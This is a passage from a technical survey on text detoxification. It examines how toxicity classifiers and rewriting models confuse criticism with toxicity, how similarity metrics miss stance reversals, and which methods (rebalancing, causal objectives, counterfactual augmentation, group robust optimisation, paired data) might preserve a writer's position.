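Labelling sentiment by machine is cheaper, but many sentiment tools treat profanity as negative. Suppose that half of the toxic comments and half of the civil ones are really negative, so there is no link. The tool labels all of these correctly, but it also wrongly labels 60% of the other toxic comments as negative because they contain swearing, and 10% of the other civil ones. In total, it labels 80% of toxic comments and 55% of civil comments as negative, which gives an odds ratio of 3.3 entirely because of its mistakes.

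Wang and Culotta (2020) warn in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* that toxicity and sentiment have "no direct relation". This claim is too strong for insults, but it applies to friendly swearing.

People can check a tool by labeling a few hundred toxic and a few hundred civil comments and comparing its error rates in the two groups. They can also delete swear words that only add emphasis and score the comments again. Deleting every offensive word would remove some of the criticism too, because a word like "stupid" often expresses it.

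### Finding words that a classifier misuses

Wang and Culotta developed a way to check whether a classifier relies on such a link and to find the words responsible. They first train an ordinary classifier and list the words that most affect its decisions. For each word, they look for sentences in which a different word appears in nearly the same context, and check whether the label changes.

Their examples come from film reviews. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" begins a positive sentence, and "it's rare to see a movie that" begins a negative one, so "refreshing" probably matters. A phrase about the direction "of spielberg" matches one about the direction "of kevin", and both sentences are positive, so "Spielberg" probably doesn't. The average difference for a word w is

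τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

Here y_s is the label (1 or −1) of a sentence containing w, y_s* is the label of its closest match without w, and N is the number of sentences. If the label rarely changes between the two, the word is probably spurious.

Good matches are often hard to find, so Wang and Culotta combined τ_w with measures of how close the matches were, and trained a second classifier on words that people had marked as genuine or spurious. For toxic comments, 113 marked words were enough to reach an AUC of 0.823, meaning that the classifier correctly ranked a random genuine word against a random spurious one about 82% of the time. On toxic tweets, the AUC was 0.686.

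They then removed the words most likely to be spurious from the original toxicity classifier. Its accuracy on non-toxic sentences containing such words rose by up to 20% for comments and 30% for tweets. Performance fell on sentences where relying on spurious words had given the right answer, by about 20% in the film reviews.

Wang and Culotta's method suits criticism, although they did not study it specifically. If "this plan is terrible" and "this plan is excellent" are both labelled civil, "terrible" isn't what makes a comment toxic, and a classifier that gives it a high toxicity weight has learned a spurious correlation. Their method ranked "pathetic", a harsh judgment but not necessarily an insult, among the words most likely to be spurious in the tweets.

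### Watching words move during training

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared each word's nearest neighbours before and after they trained a language model called RoBERTa to detect toxicity. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a word's nearest neighbours are those with the most similar lists, which the model treats as similar words.

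In one experiment on Civil Comments, the source Laugier and colleagues also used, the training data was selected so that every comment containing "people" was toxic. Before training, the neighbours of "people" included "women", "person" and "citizens". Afterwards they included "stupidity", "idiots" and "coward".

They also found a case of bias that they had not created. In the original data, "Canada" was strongly associated with toxic comments, and its neighbours changed from "Spain" and "Australia" to words such as "hypocrisy", "ridiculous" and "stupid".

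To measure such changes, they calculate a spurious score:

(1/K) Σ |f*(old neighbour i) − f*(new neighbour i)|

The function f* is a reference classifier's estimate of how toxic a word is, and K, the number of neighbours compared, is 100. The word "people" scored 28.7 after training on the biased data and 2.8 after training on unbiased data. The score is a rough filter on the ordinary Civil Comments data, where human annotators agreed that five of the ten highest-scoring words and 43% of the top 50 were spurious.

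An audit for position reversal could track civil words that express disagreement, such as "mistake", "wrong" and "oppose". If these words move closer to insults during training, the classifier is probably starting to treat disagreement as toxicity.

The remedy that Chew and colleagues propose is to stop the model from drifting too far from its original understanding of words. Their most successful version for toxicity adds a penalty to the training loss:

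Σ (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

Here θ_i⁰ is a parameter's value before training and θ_i is its current value. On comments containing "people", this raised accuracy from 50.3%, about chance, to 80.9%, compared with 82.2% for a model trained on unbiased data. Accuracy on data with the original bias fell slightly, from 86.5% to 84.8%. These results are for a classifier, and a rewriting model may respond differently.

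Neither method is likely to find every shortcut, because some involve no particular word. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, trained BERT to predict how reviewers rated the feel of a beer in the mouth. In the training reviews, comments on the smell always had the same rating as comments on the feel. BERT was right 91.2% of the time on similar reviews, but only 69.5% when the researchers changed the pairing. It had partly learned to predict the rating for feel from the opinion of the smell. A similar test for toxicity would use comments that reverse the usual pattern, with civil critics and rude supporters.

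### Measuring errors on civil criticism and toxic support

Borkan and colleagues designed a set of measures for this kind of test. They used the measures on comments that mention particular groups of people, but the same measures work when the "group" is critical comments and all the other comments are approving. The first three measures are AUCs. An AUC here is the probability that a random civil comment gets a lower toxicity score than a random toxic one.

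| Measure | Civil comments compared | Toxic comments compared | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Critical | Critical | The classifier can't tell criticism from abuse |
| BPSN AUC | Critical | Approving | It confuses criticism with toxicity |
| BNSP AUC | Approving | Critical | It misses abuse from critics |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic. It is the most useful of the three metrics for detecting this bias. Suppose three civil criticisms score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for toxicity, and three rude messages of support score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If each criticism is paired with each rude message, the rude message scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.89.

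A model can separate toxic from harmless comments well within a group and still score the group's harmless comments too high. Borkan and colleagues tested an early Perspective model on artificial sentences. Among those containing the word "homosexual", it separated toxic from harmless ones almost perfectly, with a subgroup AUC of 0.98. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that harmless sentences with the word usually scored higher than toxic sentences without it. A later version had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

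Their other measure, the average equality gap, matters when a classifier provides the reward for a rewriting model. For civil comments it is

½ − P(approving comment scores higher than critical comment)

The gap is 0 if neither civil criticism nor civil approval tends to score higher, and 0.5 if the criticism always does. A classifier could score every civil comment below every toxic one, for a perfect AUC, and still have a gap of 0.5. It would detect toxicity well but be biased if used as a reward. Borkan and colleagues found a milder version of this with the word "bisexual" in the later Perspective model, where the BPSN AUC was 0.99 but the gap for harmless sentences was 0.41.

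### Why the usual scores miss reversals

Similarity scores can miss a reversed opinion because reversing it may take only one changed word. In Laugier and colleagues' tests, human rewrites that deliberately reversed the opinions in Yelp reviews scored higher on similarity than human rewrites meant to preserve the meaning of toxic comments. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but a high score doesn't show that a rewrite kept the original opinion.

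*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that this kind of similarity mainly reflects topic and does not account for negation. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the Czech for "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" as a pair likely to have the same problem. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences that both meant funding may be available had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

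Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working system that used a similarity cutoff of 0.60 to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites Frias gave it. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The underlying scores were even worse for detecting changes from "must" to "should", which resemble softening, than for detecting negation.

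Detoxification researchers use similar cutoffs. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which built a collection of hate speech paired with civil rewrites, used a language model to judge whether each rewrite kept the meaning. As a further check, it counted a similarity score above 0.70 as "the same meaning". Scores from different systems aren't directly comparable, but a cutoff at that level may well let through a rewrite that differs from the original by one crucial word.

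Combining similarity with other scores can make matters worse. On the combined score that Laugier and colleagues used, random civil sentences beat both versions of Style Transformer, and the arithmetic shows why. With accuracy, similarity and the inverse of perplexity in that order, the random sentences scored

(1.00 × 0.200 × 1/6.6)^(1/3) = 0.31

The better version of Style Transformer scored

(0.978 × 0.683 × 1/47.2)^(1/3) = 0.24

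Its rewrites were more than three times as similar to the original comments as the random sentences were, but the random sentences' perplexity was about one-seventh as high. Their gain in fluency therefore outweighed their loss of content.

Newer scoring methods are better at rejecting unrelated text. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025), a public competition, multiplied three scores for each rewrite before averaging the results. It compared each rewrite with both the original and a version written by a person. But none of the three scores measures stance. One of the competition's examples changes an obscene complaint to "what a bad excuse for a reason". A system that wrote "good" instead of "bad" would reverse the stance but match the human version in every other word.

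Average scores also hide rare failures. Suppose a faithful rewrite scores 0.81 and one that reverses the comment's meaning scores 0.72. If a model reverses one comment in 20, its average score falls by less than 0.005.

### Do automatic judges agree with people?

Researchers often test a measure by comparing it with human ratings. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) showed how much the result depends on the rewrites being rated. They first used the output of existing systems for tasks such as making text more formal or simpler, then wrote new examples with deliberate errors, such as swapped, missing or invented information. The table compares their results for the existing systems' output, averaged over five datasets, with those for the 50 new detoxification examples. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement with the human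 ratings.

| Measure of content preservation | Ordinary system output | Detoxification with deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared words) | 0.57 | −0.45 |
| Similarity of whole-sentence representations | 0.62 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| BERTScore (similarity of individual words in context) | 0.69 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| BLEURT (a BERT model trained to score text) | 0.68 | 0.45 |
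| Llama 3 70B, asked to give a score | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The language model was no better than the best similarity measures on ordinary output, but much better on the new examples. Pauli and colleagues suggest that similarity measures do well on ordinary output only because the successful rewrites happen to stay close to the original wording and the failures don't.

The negative correlations exaggerate how badly similarity measures perform, though. For each original, the researchers wrote a faithful rewrite with very different wording and an unfaithful one that stayed closer to the original. Any measure of wording will rank such pairs in the wrong order. Frias found that this design can make almost any similarity measure look worse than chance. When he balanced the wording, the two best of his nine versions ranked a faithful rewrite above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Some similarity measures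 can therefore help identify reversals, but not with a single cutoff, because the right cutoff depends on how much the wording changed.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) used 16,600 rewrites from 20 detoxification systems in nine languages. In six of the languages, though not English, a similarity score agreed with people's judgments of content better than any of six general language models did. This seems to contradict Pauli and colleagues, but both results can hold if outright reversals are rare in ordinary output, because a measure can then miss them and still agree well with people overall.

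Protasov and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on human ratings. It was among the best at judging content in most of the languages, even for systems whose output was not in its training data. A similar model was used to re-rank the entries in the 2025 competition. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a system that came first in several languages on the automatic scores but third overall in the new ranking. In English, the leading team scored 0.893 in that ranking and the human rewrites 0.846. That order may be right, but the scores combine politeness, fluency and content, so they don't show which rewrites kept the writer's position.

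All of these language models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may agree with people more often.

### Checking stance directly

A more direct check is to compare the stance of the original with that of the rewrite. General language models can label stance without special training. *Finding Common Ground* (2025) reports competitive accuracy with a basic prompt on VAST, a public stance dataset. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) lists several studies that compare language models' stance labels with those of crowd workers. These studies mostly label single posts, whereas this check needs correct labels for both the original and the rewrite.

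Comparing a classifier's labels for the original and the rewrite compounds its errors. Suppose it chooses the right side 80% of the time, and its errors on the two texts are independent. Its labels will then differ in 32% of the pairs where the stance didn't change. If 5% of rewrites reverse the stance, only about one in ten of the reversals it reports will be real. Having people label the originals helps, because the classifier can then misread only the rewrite. It also avoids a bias, since stance classifiers can mistake insults against an opponent for opposition to the target.

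A judge that checks whether a rewrite reversed a comment's position needs "neutral" and "unclear" as possible answers, in addition to "favor" and "against". The prompt in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) allows only "FAVOR" or "AGAINST". With those options, a judge would have to assign a side to the rewrite "dubya was a republican", which no longer takes one.

Another approach is to use an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A contradiction between the original and the rewrite would suggest that the rewrite reversed the original's meaning. Softening is harder to spot, because "banning cars may have some drawbacks" follows from "banning cars would be a disaster". It helps to also test whether the original follows from the rewrite, since the stronger claim doesn't follow from the weaker one.

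The evidence for entailment models is discouraging so far. Frias tried one that had an AUC of 0.831 on his first set of rewritten instructions, but 0.533, close to chance, on a set written separately. The second set had only 40 examples, and instructions are not comments, so this result doesn't show that entailment models fail in general. It is still a good reason to test any checker on examples its developers did not write.

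Human judgement remains the standard, but raters need a clear question. Raters reached an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect, on Pauli and colleagues' detoxification examples, compared with the 0.31 that Dale and colleagues reported for content. The errors in Pauli and colleagues' examples were deliberate, and probably easier to recognise than a real system's mistakes. To judge stance, raters should know its target and see the comment being answered, if there was one.

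Before using an automatic checker, developers can test it on rewrites that balance wording and stance, as Frias did with instructions. In this example, the original comment is "Banning cars from the centre is a stupid idea".

| | Same position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar wording** | "Banning cars from the centre is a bad idea." | "Banning cars from the centre is a good idea." |
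| **Different wording** | "The council should keep the streets open to traffic." | "I hope the council makes the streets traffic-free." |

A useful checker accepts both rewrites on the left and rejects both on the right. A checker that mainly measures wording accepts both in the top row and rejects both in the bottom row.

### A test for the rewriting model

The rewriting model needs a different test, with inputs that cover all four combinations of toxic or civil wording and support or opposition. The inputs should otherwise be as alike as possible.

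| Input | Wording | Stance | Faithful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banning cars is a terrible idea, you morons." | Toxic | Opposed | "Banning cars is a terrible idea." |
| "Banning cars is a wonderful idea, you morons." | Toxic | Supportive | "Banning cars is a wonderful idea." |
| "Banning cars is a terrible idea." | Civil | Opposed | No change |
| "Banning cars is a wonderful idea." | Civil | Supportive | No change |

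If the model has learned that civil comments are approving, it should reverse the opinion in the first comment more often than in the second, whereas if it is generally bad at preserving opinions, it should reverse both about equally often. The third comment contains no insult, so if the model turns it into praise, the difficulty of removing an insult can't be the reason.

In these examples, sentiment and stance go together. To separate them, the test should also include pairs such as "only a moron would ban cars" and "only a moron would allow cars". Both are negative, but their writers disagree about banning cars. A model that replaces "a moron" with "a wise person" will reverse the stance of both, whereas one biased towards banning cars will reverse only the first.

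The test needs many targets and phrasings, and people should judge the outputs. Even if a model reverses none of 100 comments of one type, its true reversal rate could be about 3%. The test should also include real comments, because Borkan and colleagues found more bias in toxicity classifiers with real comments than with sentences built from templates, which were too simple to reveal the subtler errors.

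## Does rebalancing the data or changing the training objective help?

Rebalancing the data and changing the training objective have both reduced similar biases, but no published study appears to have tested either on position reversal. The closest evidence comes from models that change a text's formality or sentiment, and most of the rest comes from classifiers, which only label text. A method that stops a classifier from treating criticism as toxic may not stop a rewriting model from replacing criticism with praise.

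| Method | What it would need here, besides toxicity labels | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | Stance labels for the comments it weights or discards | Rewriting (formality and other styles) and classification |
| Causal model | Stance labels for a small share of comments | Rewriting and generation (mainly sentiment) |
| Counterfactual augmentation | Edited copies of comments | Classification |
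| Group robust optimisation | Stance labels for every training comment | Classification |
| Debiased training | A list of misleading cues, such as swear words | Classification |

### Weighting comments to remove the link

Rebalancing changes how much each kind of comment counts in training. Take the earlier example in which 90% of toxic comments and half of civil ones are critical, a correlation of 0.44, and suppose there are 1,000 comments of each kind. To remove the correlation, a developer can give every comment in a group the weight

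w = number wanted in the group / number actually in the group

and multiply the comment's training loss by w. Several choices of "number wanted" bring the correlation to zero.

| Target | Toxic, critical | Toxic, approving | Civil, critical | Civil, approving | Criticism in each collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal groups | 0.56 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Same overall share of criticism as before | 0.78 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 70% |
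| Civil comments match the toxic ones | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 90% |

Any of these would help a method that matches distributions, such as cross-alignment. They may not all help CAE-T5, because four equal groups would leave as much praise as before in the civil comments its decoder learns from.

Matching the sentiment of the civil comments to that of the toxic ones looks better for CAE-T5. Each batch of 64 civil sentences would contain about 58 critical and 6 approving ones. The millions of civil sentences should include plenty of criticism, but someone would have to label it. The model might also start turning praise into criticism when it rewrites the few toxic comments that approve of their target.

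The other two targets depend heavily on toxic praise, which is rare. If the four groups are weighted equally, each of the 100 approving toxic comments counts five times, and so does any mistake in its label. If a stance classifier mislabels 5% of the toxic comments in each direction, the group labeled "toxic praise" will contain 95 approving comments and 45 critical ones, so about a third of it will be criticism. Developers can discard comments instead of weighting them, but cutting every group to 100 would leave only 400 of the 2,000 comments.

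### Balanced styles in a rewriting model

Das, Ma and Kang (2023), in *Balancing Effect of Training Dataset Distribution of Multiple Styles*, tested equal groups on a rewriting model, though not for toxicity. They wanted to change several styles at once, such as formality and arousal (roughly, how emotionally charged a text is). They had no paired data, so they made artificial pairs:

1. A version of T5 paraphrased each sentence, which was supposed to strip out its style.
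2. A classifier scored the sentence and its paraphrase for each style, on five levels from "very low" to "very high". The researchers kept only pairs whose levels differed.
3. They discarded pairs until every combination of styles was as rare as the rarest one.
4. Another T5 model learned to turn each paraphrase back into the original sentence, given the style levels of both.

A user rewrites a new sentence by asking this last model for different levels. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model, also on 13,580 examples, without equalising the combinations.

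| Combination | Balanced data | Skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, aroused | 3,395 | 8,685 |
| Formal, unaroused | 3,395 | 2,792 |
| Informal, aroused | 3,395 | 1,275 |
| Informal, unaroused | 3,395 | 828 |

The researchers repeated the comparison after adding biased wording as a third style, and again after adding sentiment as a fourth. With two, three or four styles, the model trained on balanced data produced the requested levels more often. With three styles, it also produced more of the rare combinations, such as informal, unbiased and unaroused text.

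This is encouraging, but formality and arousal were only weakly correlated in the skewed data (about 0.12, from the counts above, compared with 0.44 in the toxicity example). The larger imbalance was in formality, with 85% of the skewed examples being formal. Balancing more than tripled the number of informal examples, which could explain the improvement even if the correlation had no effect.

Balancing the data also did little to improve content preservation. For both the most common and the rarest combination of three styles, similarity to the original was 0.92 or 0.93 whether the model was trained on balanced or skewed data. Two of the four printed examples suggest that the balanced model could reverse an opinion. In one input, the writer hoped Donald Trump would run for a third party and take millions of Republican votes. The balanced model's version began "It wouldn't be nice if Trump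 went to the third party", while the skewed model kept the hope. In the other, the writer joked about discovering happiness only on getting married, when it was too late. The balanced model dropped the punchline and left what reads as sincere praise of marriage. Two examples can't show that balancing made such errors more common, but they do show that a model can get the requested style right and still make them.

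Das and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to label the training data and to score the rewrites, so a model could score well by reproducing the classifier's mistakes. They did no human evaluation, though they acknowledge that the task needs it. They also don't claim that balancing works for "entangled" styles, and toxicity and negativity are entangled.

### Rebalancing toxicity classifiers

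Studies of classifiers provide more evidence on rebalancing, some of it from Civil Comments. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) divided 269,038 of its comments into four groups, by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned an identity such as a religion or race. They trained BERT in several ways and measured each version's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

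| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.3% |
| Equal toxic and civil comments, by discarding | 51.2% |
| Equal toxic and civil comments, by weighting | 67.5% |
| Four equal groups, by discarding | 71.8% |
| Four equal groups, by weighting | 72.0% |
| Group robust optimisation | 69.9% |

Cutting the data to four equal groups worked as well as weighting all the comments, even though it kept only about 19% of them. But the smallest group had 12,731 comments, and toxic praise might be much scarcer in other datasets. Losing data may also hurt a rewriting model more than a classifier, because a rewriting model has to learn to write fluently as well.

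Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels mattered most for choosing which version of a model to keep. When they made that choice without group labels, average worst-group accuracy across four datasets fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. By analogy, a developer who can afford only a few thousand stance labels could start by using them to choose between trained models.

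Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that choosing the wrong groups for bias mitigation can do harm. In one experiment, they selected comments from Civil Comments so that toxicity was strongly linked to mentions of gender. The strength of the link also differed between comments that mentioned religion and comments that didn't. A normally trained classifier scored 0.886 on similar comments but only 0.726 on comments without the link.

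Half of these comments were already toxic and half already mentioned gender, so balancing either property alone could not have changed anything. The classifier improved when the researchers balanced the four combinations of toxicity and gender mention. For detoxification, this means that the ratio of critical to approving comments has to be the same in the toxic and civil collections. Having equal numbers of each in the dataset as a whole is not enough.

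Balancing by the third property tended to reduce performance. It did so in 10 of 16 experiments across four datasets and four methods, even though accuracy had differed between groups defined by that property. The equivalent mistake with comments would be to balance the data by topic alone because a model does badly on one topic.

Weighting and group robust optimisation became less effective when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but they still worked better than ordinary training. Automatic stance labels might therefore be accurate enough for these methods, at least when training a classifier.

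### A causal model of the text

Hu and Li changed the training objective instead of the data. They tested the new objective on the biased Yelp reviews described earlier, in which positive reviews were mostly about restaurants.

Their solution starts from a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. It has four parts:

- **a** is the property to control, here sentiment.
- **x** is the text.
- **z** is a confounder, something that influences both the property and the text. A restaurant's popularity, for example, affects how positive its reviews are and what they mention. Nobody observes z directly, so the model represents it as a list of numbers.
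- **c** is a proxy, an observable sign of z, here the type of business.

Arrows run from z to a, x and c, and from a to x. For detoxification, a would be toxicity and c would be the writer's stance. This fits reasonably well, since strong opposition can make a writer both more critical and more insulting.

An ordinary model learns which texts usually accompany a property:

p(x | a) = Σ_z p(x | a, z) p(z | a)

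The causal version asks what the text would be if someone set the property from outside, written do(a):

p(x | do(a)) = Σ_z p(x | a, z) p(z)

The causal model differs from the ordinary one only in using p(z) instead of p(z | a). In the example with 2,000 comments, suppose z records only whether a comment is critical. Half of the civil comments and 70% of all comments are critical. When asked for a civil comment, the ordinary model would therefore write criticism half the time and the causal model 70% of the time. Weighting by p(a) / p(a | z) can achieve the same result. For civil criticism, the weight is 0.5 ÷ (500/1,400), or 1.4, as in the second row of the weighting table. Hu and Li proposed such weights to correct existing language models but did not test them.

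Rewriting involves a different calculation, because the original text provides information about z. The model infers z from the original, sets a to the new value, and writes a text from the new a and the same z. If z has captured the writer's stance, the rewrite should keep that stance.

The basic training resembles that of other models that compress and restore text. The model learns to reconstruct each review from a and z, and to predict a and c from z. Hu and Li then add three objectives for the rewritten text:

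1. A classifier should find the requested property in the rewrite.
2. The z inferred from the rewrite should be close to the z inferred from the original.
3. The z inferred from the rewrite should still predict c, when c is known.

Only the second and third might protect a writer's stance. To measure their effect, Hu and Li trained the model with and without them, then used each version to reverse the sentiment of reviews while keeping the type of business. In the third column below, 50% would mean no bias.

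| Training | Sentiment changed as requested | Type of business follows the biased pattern | Overlap with the original (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First objective only | 75.0% | 67.8% | 36.3 |
| All three objectives | 77.0% | 61.4% | 42.3 |

The extra objectives removed only about a third of the bias and kept more of the original wording. This is the best direct evidence that changing the objective can reduce this kind of bias in rewriting. The gains were larger when the model wrote new reviews, which followed the biased pattern 59.8% of the time, compared with 78.7% for an ordinary language model. For biographies that linked gender with occupation, the figures were 62.4% and 84.7%.

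The method needs few extra labels. Only 10,000 of the 510,000 training reviews had a label for the type of business, and about 1,000 of those did not fit the biased pattern. Collecting 10,000 stance labels would be expensive but realistic.

However, stance may be harder to protect than the type of business. A review can mention pizza whether it is positive or negative, but a single word often conveys both an insult and a verdict. The first objective also relies on a classifier trained on the biased data. The network that infers z from a rewrite receives c as an input when c is known, so in principle it could pass the stance label straight into z and satisfy the third objective even if the rewrite had lost the stance.

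Later work on text generation also addresses links between properties. In *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) add artificial examples during training, each a list of numbers representing a missing combination of properties. They report better control than earlier methods on both balanced and imbalanced data.

In *C³TG* (2025), researchers use classifiers to score a large corpus for emotion, style, tone and topic, then calculate the correlation between each pair of properties. When their system adjusts one property, it penalises unwanted changes in the others, with penalties based on those correlations. A detoxification system could similarly penalise changes in stance while it reduces toxicity. The penalty would depend on the stance classifier's accuracy, because a classifier that mistakes insults for opposition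 could penalise the removal of an insult.

### Adding edited examples

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited copies of training texts to the data. People edit each copy to change one property and as little else as possible. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. For example, a worker could change "worst" to "wildest" in a review's description of a sports film scene and raise the rating from 3 stars to 8.

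Before the editing, classifiers treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Workers rarely needed to change such words, so after editing the words appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews and were no longer useful clues. The table compares classifiers each trained on about 3,400 reviews.

| Training reviews | Simple word-based classifier, original reviews | Same classifier, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
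|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| Half originals, half edited copies | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Training on the edited copies made the classifiers much more accurate on edited reviews and slightly less accurate on the originals. The test on edited reviews favours this method because the training and test edits came from the same task. But BERT's accuracy also rose on text from other sources, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

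Each human edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated edits automatically and allowed larger changes to the text, because minimal edits tend to be simplistic. In some settings, training on these edits improved sentiment classifiers more than training on the human edits did.

For toxicity, editors could reverse the stance of civil comments, changing "Banning cars would be a mistake" to "Banning cars would be a great step". Both versions are civil, so a classifier trained on them should be less likely to treat opposition as toxic. Models can already reverse opinions well, as CAE-T5 did on Yelp reviews, so software could produce many of these edits. A rewriting model might benefit less, because adding a reversed copy of every civil comment makes the civil collection exactly half praise. Editors could instead remove the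 insults from toxic comments and keep the stance, but that produces paired data, which allows a different kind of training.

### Training on the group with the worst results

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do badly on a small group at little cost. Group robust optimisation minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max_g E[loss on group g]

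Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give each group a weight q_g and update it throughout training:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss_g)

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. The constant η controls how quickly they change. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 1 and 2, an η of 0.1 moves the weights to about 47.5% and 52.5%. Training therefore gives more weight to the second group until its loss is no higher than the first group's.

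Rebalancing the data or changing the training objective does little if the model can memorise its training data, because the loss is then close to zero for every group. In a test on photographs of celebrities, ordinary training and group robust training both produced models that identified hair colour correctly for only 41.1% of blond men. With a strong penalty on large parameter values, which prevents memorisation, accuracy for blond men was 86.7% with group robust training and 37.8% with ordinary training.

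Sagawa and colleagues also tested whether BERT could tell if two sentences contradicted each other. In the training data, words such as "never" were a misleading sign of contradiction. When training was stopped early, before the model memorised the data, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with the group robust method and 66.0% with ordinary training.

Simply giving rare groups more weight did not help in this test. After a wider search for the best settings, weighting scored 64.8%, ordinary training 66.4% and group robust optimisation 77.7%. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 examples, and the researchers suspect that weighting overemphasised it. Idrissi and colleagues later found a small benefit from weighting on the same data, so the result may depend on the settings. In their results on Civil Comments, group robust optimisation was no better than weighting.

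All these results are for classifiers, where a high loss means the model gave wrong answers. Group robust optimisation could make CAE-T5 equally good at restoring damaged criticism and damaged praise, but that would not stop the model from turning one into the other. The method could also give extra weight to a group just because its sentences are harder to predict.

### Why debiasing toxicity detectors is difficult

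Toxicity detectors have proved harder to correct than some other classifiers. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) wanted detectors to stop flagging harmless swearing and harmless tweets in African American English. They worked with 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic.

In one method, researchers train two models together. The first receives only the number of swear words in a tweet, while the main model receives the full text. Because the two models make a joint prediction during training, the main model gains little from learning what the swear word count already predicts. After training, the researchers discard the first model. A similar system could address the link between toxicity and negative sentiment by giving the first model only a comment's sentiment.

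They also tried training on selected thirds of the data, chosen by how confident a model was in each tweet's correct label as training progressed. The model had low confidence on the "hard" third and high confidence on the "easy" third.

| Training | Correlation between swearing and toxic labels in the data | Harmless tweets with swearing wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 64.7% | 94.2% |
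| With the swear-word model | 0.67 | 43.7% | 89.7% |
| Hard third only | 0.58 | 62.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy third only | 0.77 | 60.3% | 94.0% |

Training with the swear-word model reduced false alarms the most, but it also lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Swearing, like negativity, can be misleading, but it is also real evidence of toxicity, so a detector that ignored it completely would probably miss some abuse.

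Results from the two selected thirds suggest that a lower correlation in the data doesn't guarantee a less biased model. The easy third had a stronger link between swearing and toxicity than the full data, yet the model trained on it flagged slightly fewer harmless tweets. The differences are small, and the results varied between runs. Zhou and colleagues also selected tweets by difficulty rather than balancing the groups directly, so this is weaker evidence against weighting.

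Correcting the labels worked better for dialect. The researchers used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into the variety of English more common among white Americans. If a classifier no longer classified the translated tweet as toxic, they changed the original's label to non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

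A detector trained on the new labels flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in African American English, down from 16.8%. The best of the other methods reached 13.7%. The gap between its flagging rates for Black and white authors also narrowed, from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. The researchers present this only as a proof of concept and warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English in training.

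The equivalent for detoxification would be to have people recheck politely worded criticism that the original raters called toxic. If Laugier and colleagues' classifier learned from those ratings that criticism is slightly toxic, many polite objections would have missed the cutoff for their civil collection. Correcting the labels and sorting the sentences again could add these objections to the collection, so that a rewriting model could learn from them.

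## Do paired examples, local edits and meaning rewards keep the writer's position?

Developers can also leave the comment collections as they are and constrain each rewrite. They can train a model on paired examples written by people, let it change only the offensive words, or reward it for staying close to the original meaning. The evidence is best for paired examples, because people compared both versions of each sentence and checked that they meant the same thing. But the main studies of these methods did not count how often a rewrite reversed the writer's position. Most of their scores measure similarity, which can stay high even when one changed word reverses an opinion.

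### Pairs that crowd workers wrote and checked

Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, collected civil rewrites of 12,610 toxic English sentences. They started with 21,000 sentences, a third each from Jigsaw's comment data, Reddit and Twitter, and gave every sentence to three crowd workers. The work had three steps:

1. **Rewriting.** A worker makes the sentence inoffensive without changing its meaning, or chooses "I can't rewrite the text".
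2. **Meaning check.** Workers see the original and the rewrite and answer whether they mean the same.
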